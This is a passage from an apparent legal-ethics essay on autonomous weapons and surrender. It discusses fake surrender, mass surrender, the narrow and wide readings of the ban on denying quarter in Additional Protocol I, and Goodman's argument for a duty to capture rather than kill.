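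Some evidence suggests that suspicion spreads in this way. Jasutis and colleagues cite the Sri Lankan army, which in 2001 reported killing many Tamil Tiger fighters but taking very few prisoners. Its chief said that the Tigers hid suicide bombers among people who were surrendering, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking a prisoner. He had an obvious motive to blame the enemy for how few prisoners his army took. In Iraq in 2003, after Iraqis pretending to surrender ambushed and killed US Marines, American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who behaved wrongly while surrendering.

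In both wars, a false surrender could kill the soldier who accepted it, whereas when a munition is on its own, only the munition can be lost. The inference in the fourth step is also bad. Even if 90 of every 100 soldiers who surrendered to machines meant to go back, attacking all of them would kill ten who did not. The law already tolerates the return of some soldiers to the fight, since the guards who leave their 60 prisoners know that many may fight again.

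Some surrenders to machines would be insincere, and one way to avoid this problem is to deny that anyone can surrender to a machine. Sparrow attributes to the military ethicist Stephen Coleman the view that surrender requires a unit able to accept it and take effective control. If so, autonomous weapons would not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow replies that this would arguably make them unethical in a wide range of roles. His objection seems right, because the weapons would then disregard sincere surrenders as well as insincere ones.

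### Ways to make surrender stick

A *fixed waiting period* would bind the soldier for perhaps six hours after the weapon leaves, then free him. No treaty sets such a period, and he may have no watch. At the invented death rate of 5 per cent an hour used earlier for a man in the open, he would have a 26 per cent chance of dying during the six hours. A soldier who was only pretending to surrender could leave as soon as nobody was watching. The period works better as an instruction from the captor, whose reasonable orders a surrendered soldier must obey. Given a message such as "stay in the ditch until dark, then you may go", the man knows what he has to do and when he is free to leave.

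Disarming him is more useful. The munition could tell him to leave his rifle on the ground and walk 150 metres away. If it has to destroy itself anyway, it could then dive onto the rifle. This adapts a proposal by John Canning, whom Sparrow describes as an early advocate of limiting what autonomous weapons attack. One option was to attack the enemy's weapons instead of the people holding them. But an explosion may draw fire, and the man will think the weapon is attacking him after all unless it warns him. Disarming him probably keeps him out of the fighting for hours rather than weeks, because his army will have another rifle for him. It also does nothing about a soldier whose job is to direct artillery by radio.

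*Recording his identity* would help commanders find out how often people return to fight. The weapon could photograph his face or ask him to hold up his identity disc. But a man who surrendered on Monday and went back on Tuesday after a lawful release has done nothing wrong. If he raises his hands again on Friday, his photograph can tell a patrol to be careful and to come quickly, but it cannot justify attacking him. There is a real danger that a list of people who have surrendered before would turn into a list of people whose surrender no longer counts. If his own side got hold of the list, it could also punish him. (The record might help his family, on the other hand, if he disappears.)

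A *promise not to fight*, known as parole, has a long history. Article 21 of the Third Geneva Convention still allows it, as far as the prisoner's own country permits, but captors cannot force anyone to accept it. If a prisoner accepts, his country must not ask him for any service that would break the promise. The American military's code of conduct forbids service members to accept parole. The promise would do little to keep a conscript at the front out of the fighting, because his commander will send him back to the trench anyway and may shoot him for making it.

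All of these measures make it harder to go back, but a patrol that sometimes arrives deters fake surrender much more. Suppose a unit reaches the person in 30 per cent of surrenders. A soldier who fakes surrender three times then has about a two-in-three chance of being taken prisoner, and one who does it five times has an 83 per cent chance. If he runs when he sees the patrol, he is trying to escape and loses his protection. Even an unreliable handoff would therefore make fake surrender a poor tactic, provided the enemy knew somebody might come.

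### When alerts outnumber patrols

The opposite problem arises when large numbers of people surrender sincerely. In his August 2026 article in Articles of War, Brian Jones imagines a war between the United States and a larger army. In the first hours, the enemy's high command orders tens of thousands of soldiers it considers expendable to surrender to scattered American positions. This isn't perfidy, because the soldiers intend to become prisoners. The aim is to burden the Americans with guarding, feeding and moving them when the fighting matters most.

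No army is known to have done this on purpose. Jones extrapolates from surrenders that followed defeat, such as those of about 90,000 Germans at Stalingrad and, by commonly cited figures, 70,000 or more Iraqis in 1991. The Iraqis gave up because their position was hopeless, but American and allied units still had to divert troops and transport to deal with them.

A force that relies on autonomous weapons would reach its limit much sooner. Suppose a brigade can spare six patrols, and each can make two trips a day and bring back five people per trip. The brigade can then collect 60 people a day. If 300 people surrender to its munitions in one morning, the last will wait at least four days. At the same invented death rates as before, a person in the open would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving four days, and a person in good shelter would have a 38 per cent chance.

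Most of the alerts in a mass surrender would be real, but they might come from a wide area, since munitions search separately and find people in ones and twos. The brigade would do better to have its drones lead people to a few collection points than to answer each alert individually. If six groups of 50 walked in, the brigade would be short of search teams rather than patrols. At five minutes a person, one team would need 25 hours to search all 300 people, and three teams would need just over eight.

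Large groups are also dangerous to receive. During the battle for Mosul in 2017, according to Jasutis and colleagues, Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi forces told them to come forward in small groups, and they refused. Groups of five are safer than groups of 50, but collecting everyone then takes longer, which is also a risk.

Jones wants armies to plan for mass surrender and to give commanders advance guidance on whom to collect first and how to share the burden with allies. Among people waiting under munitions, it would be sensible to start with the badly wounded who can still survive, then collect anyone under fire without shelter. To set these priorities, an officer would need alerts that included information about shelter as well as wounds.

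He also warns against redefining prisoners to escape the duties owed to them. In 1945, the United States classified many surrendering Germans as "Disarmed Enemy Forces", outside the normal prisoner-of-war rules, partly because there were so many of them. An army with 300 unanswered alerts could similarly claim that none of the surrendering soldiers had fallen into its power. That is arguable for one man whose alert nobody has read, but much less convincing when officers have read all 300 alerts and decided to leave the soldiers where they are.

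Jones insists that a commander cannot abandon prisoners once he has taken them, and his proposals do not include release. A state bound by Additional Protocol I can release prisoners in unusual conditions, and an unforeseen mass surrender would probably qualify. Few commanders would want to send 300 trained soldiers home, but releasing them is better than leaving them in a field to die.

### Two readings of quarter

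Article 40's ban on denying quarter can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, a force gives quarter if its commanders neither order nor intend a fight without survivors. It must also stop attacking people who surrender, but it has no duty to make surrender easy.

Buchan, who sees no duty to detain, supports much of this reading. He writes that attackers need not offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, however hopeless the enemy's position. He identifies one exception in the treaty. Under Article 42, someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory must have a reasonable opportunity to surrender before being attacked, unless he is clearly engaging in a hostile act. This exception supports the narrow reading because it suggests that states wrote down a duty to offer a chance to surrender when they wanted one.

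Under the wide reading, a force must keep a real chance of surrender open. The best support for this is that Article 40 bans conducting hostilities on a no-survivors basis as well as ordering it, since an army could fight in a way that leaves no survivors without anybody giving the order. Buchan reports that lawyers have also read similar wording broadly in Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars. It forbids *ordering* that there be no survivors, and they have consistently taken this to include a duty to accept valid surrenders.

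The drafting history is less helpful. The ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) dealt with quarter and with enemies hors de combat in a single article, which States later split in two. The common origin can be cited for the wide reading, and the split for the narrow one.

If the wide reading applied to every attack, artillery fire would deny quarter, since a shell gives nobody a chance to surrender, and hardly anyone thinks that it does. The wide reading is more plausible when applied to how a force fights over a whole area. Infantry usually arrive after a barrage, and the survivors can surrender to them. In a sector where machines hunt people for weeks with no infantry behind them, those people may never get a chance to surrender.

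| Weapon | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has a working handoff | Gives quarter | Gives quarter, if units normally answer alerts |
| Holds fire, but nobody plans to take custody | Gives quarter | Doubtful |
| Neither holds fire nor has a custody plan | Depends on what commanders ordered or intended | Denies quarter if people have no other way to surrender |

A *working handoff* can sometimes fail. If enemy drones stop the patrol, the force has still offered a real chance. But if officers routinely leave alerts unread, the force has no working handoff, however good its equipment is.

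A weapon that *only holds fire* meets the most basic requirement of quarter, because it leaves the man alive. Whether he has had a real chance to surrender depends on what he can do next. If every other weapon in the sector also holds fire and there is a safe way to the enemy's lines, he can finish surrendering on foot. If he is 20 kilometres from anyone who could receive him, he has survived one attack but remains in the war. This arrangement is also the most exposed to Dunn's puzzle, because commanders who watch the same squads raise their hands every week will want to switch the hold off.

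A weapon that does neither can be lawful. One that dives at a moving armoured vehicle within seconds of launch is tightly constrained, like the Mk 48 torpedo. The design is much harder to defend in a munition that searches for individual soldiers for half an hour. Each killing of someone whose surrender was clear breaches Article 41 on either reading of quarter. On the narrow reading, a denial of quarter would still require evidence of purpose, and knowing that some surrendering people will die may not be enough. But a commander's decision to disable a working surrender detector because prisoners were a nuisance would be good evidence of that purpose.

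The narrow reading fits the treaty better, and a court would probably start with it. The wide reading is more useful for planning an operation, because under it planners have to ask before launch where a surrendering person should go. The December 2025 UN draft on autonomous weapons does not appear to address custody, and there is no sign that the final report of September 2026 does.

Buchan notes that some courts have judged a state's use of force in civil wars by human rights law, which permits force only when it is necessary and proportionate. A state that controls the situation may then have to invite its opponents to surrender and learn their answer before it attacks. Buchan considers the law unclear. If it develops that way, a government that surrounded a house on its own territory with armed robots would probably have to give the people inside a chance to come out.

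### Capturing people who have not surrendered

All this assumes that the soldier has signalled surrender. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) argues that attackers must sometimes capture an enemy who has not surrendered. They should not wound him if capture would put him out of action, or kill him if wounding would be enough. This rule is close to one by Jean Pictet, a former vice president of the ICRC, and the ICRC took a similar position in 2009.

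One of Goodman's examples is a fighter hiding at the bottom of a well with a handgun but no food or rope. The platoon above has plenty of time, yet its commander orders three grenades dropped on him. Goodman thinks the law forbids manifestly unnecessary killing of this kind. He relies on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which bans superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, and on Article 41, which he reads as protecting people who are completely defenceless and at the enemy's mercy.

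Hays Parks, a retired American colonel, called the ICRC's version of the theory "flawed beyond repair". Other critics said that states had rejected Pictet's idea in the 1970s and that it had lain dormant since. Michael Schmitt pointed out that the treaty explicitly requires attackers to choose the option least dangerous to civilians but has no matching rule for combatants. Critics also argue that when armies prefer capture, they are following policy, such as a need for intelligence, rather than a legal duty.

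Goodman accepts that the lack of an explicit rule is a weakness. He argues that widespread restraint in practice is at least consistent with his rule, and that his opponents should produce examples of states claiming a right to kill people they could easily capture. He adds that no expert in the ICRC's consultations had claimed that killing unarmed enemies would be appropriate when soldiers could clearly capture them without undue risk. This is a good reply on the extreme cases, but it leaves the law uncertain in the far more common cases where capture is possible though inconvenient.

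Much depends on how much danger the attackers must accept. The ICRC would not require them to accept any. Israel's High Court said in a judgment on targeted killing that soldiers should always consider arrest, although it may be too dangerous to attempt.

An autonomous weapon can wait at no risk to a crew, but soldiers still have to make the capture. If a munition finds an unarmed man who has not surrendered, and the infantry would have to cross four kilometres of ground under drone attack to reach him, Goodman's rule would not require them to go. If an armed ground robot is covering the only exit from a cellar and a platoon is safely in cover 100 metres away, the case looks very much like the well, because the robot can wait until the people inside run out of water.

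Goodman also considers applying the rule to planners rather than to soldiers in the heat of battle. In his example, planners issue soldiers only machine guns to clear unarmed civilians from a bridge, so the soldiers have to use excessive force. Someone who sends only explosive robots to clear cellars while a platoon stands idle nearby makes much the same choice.
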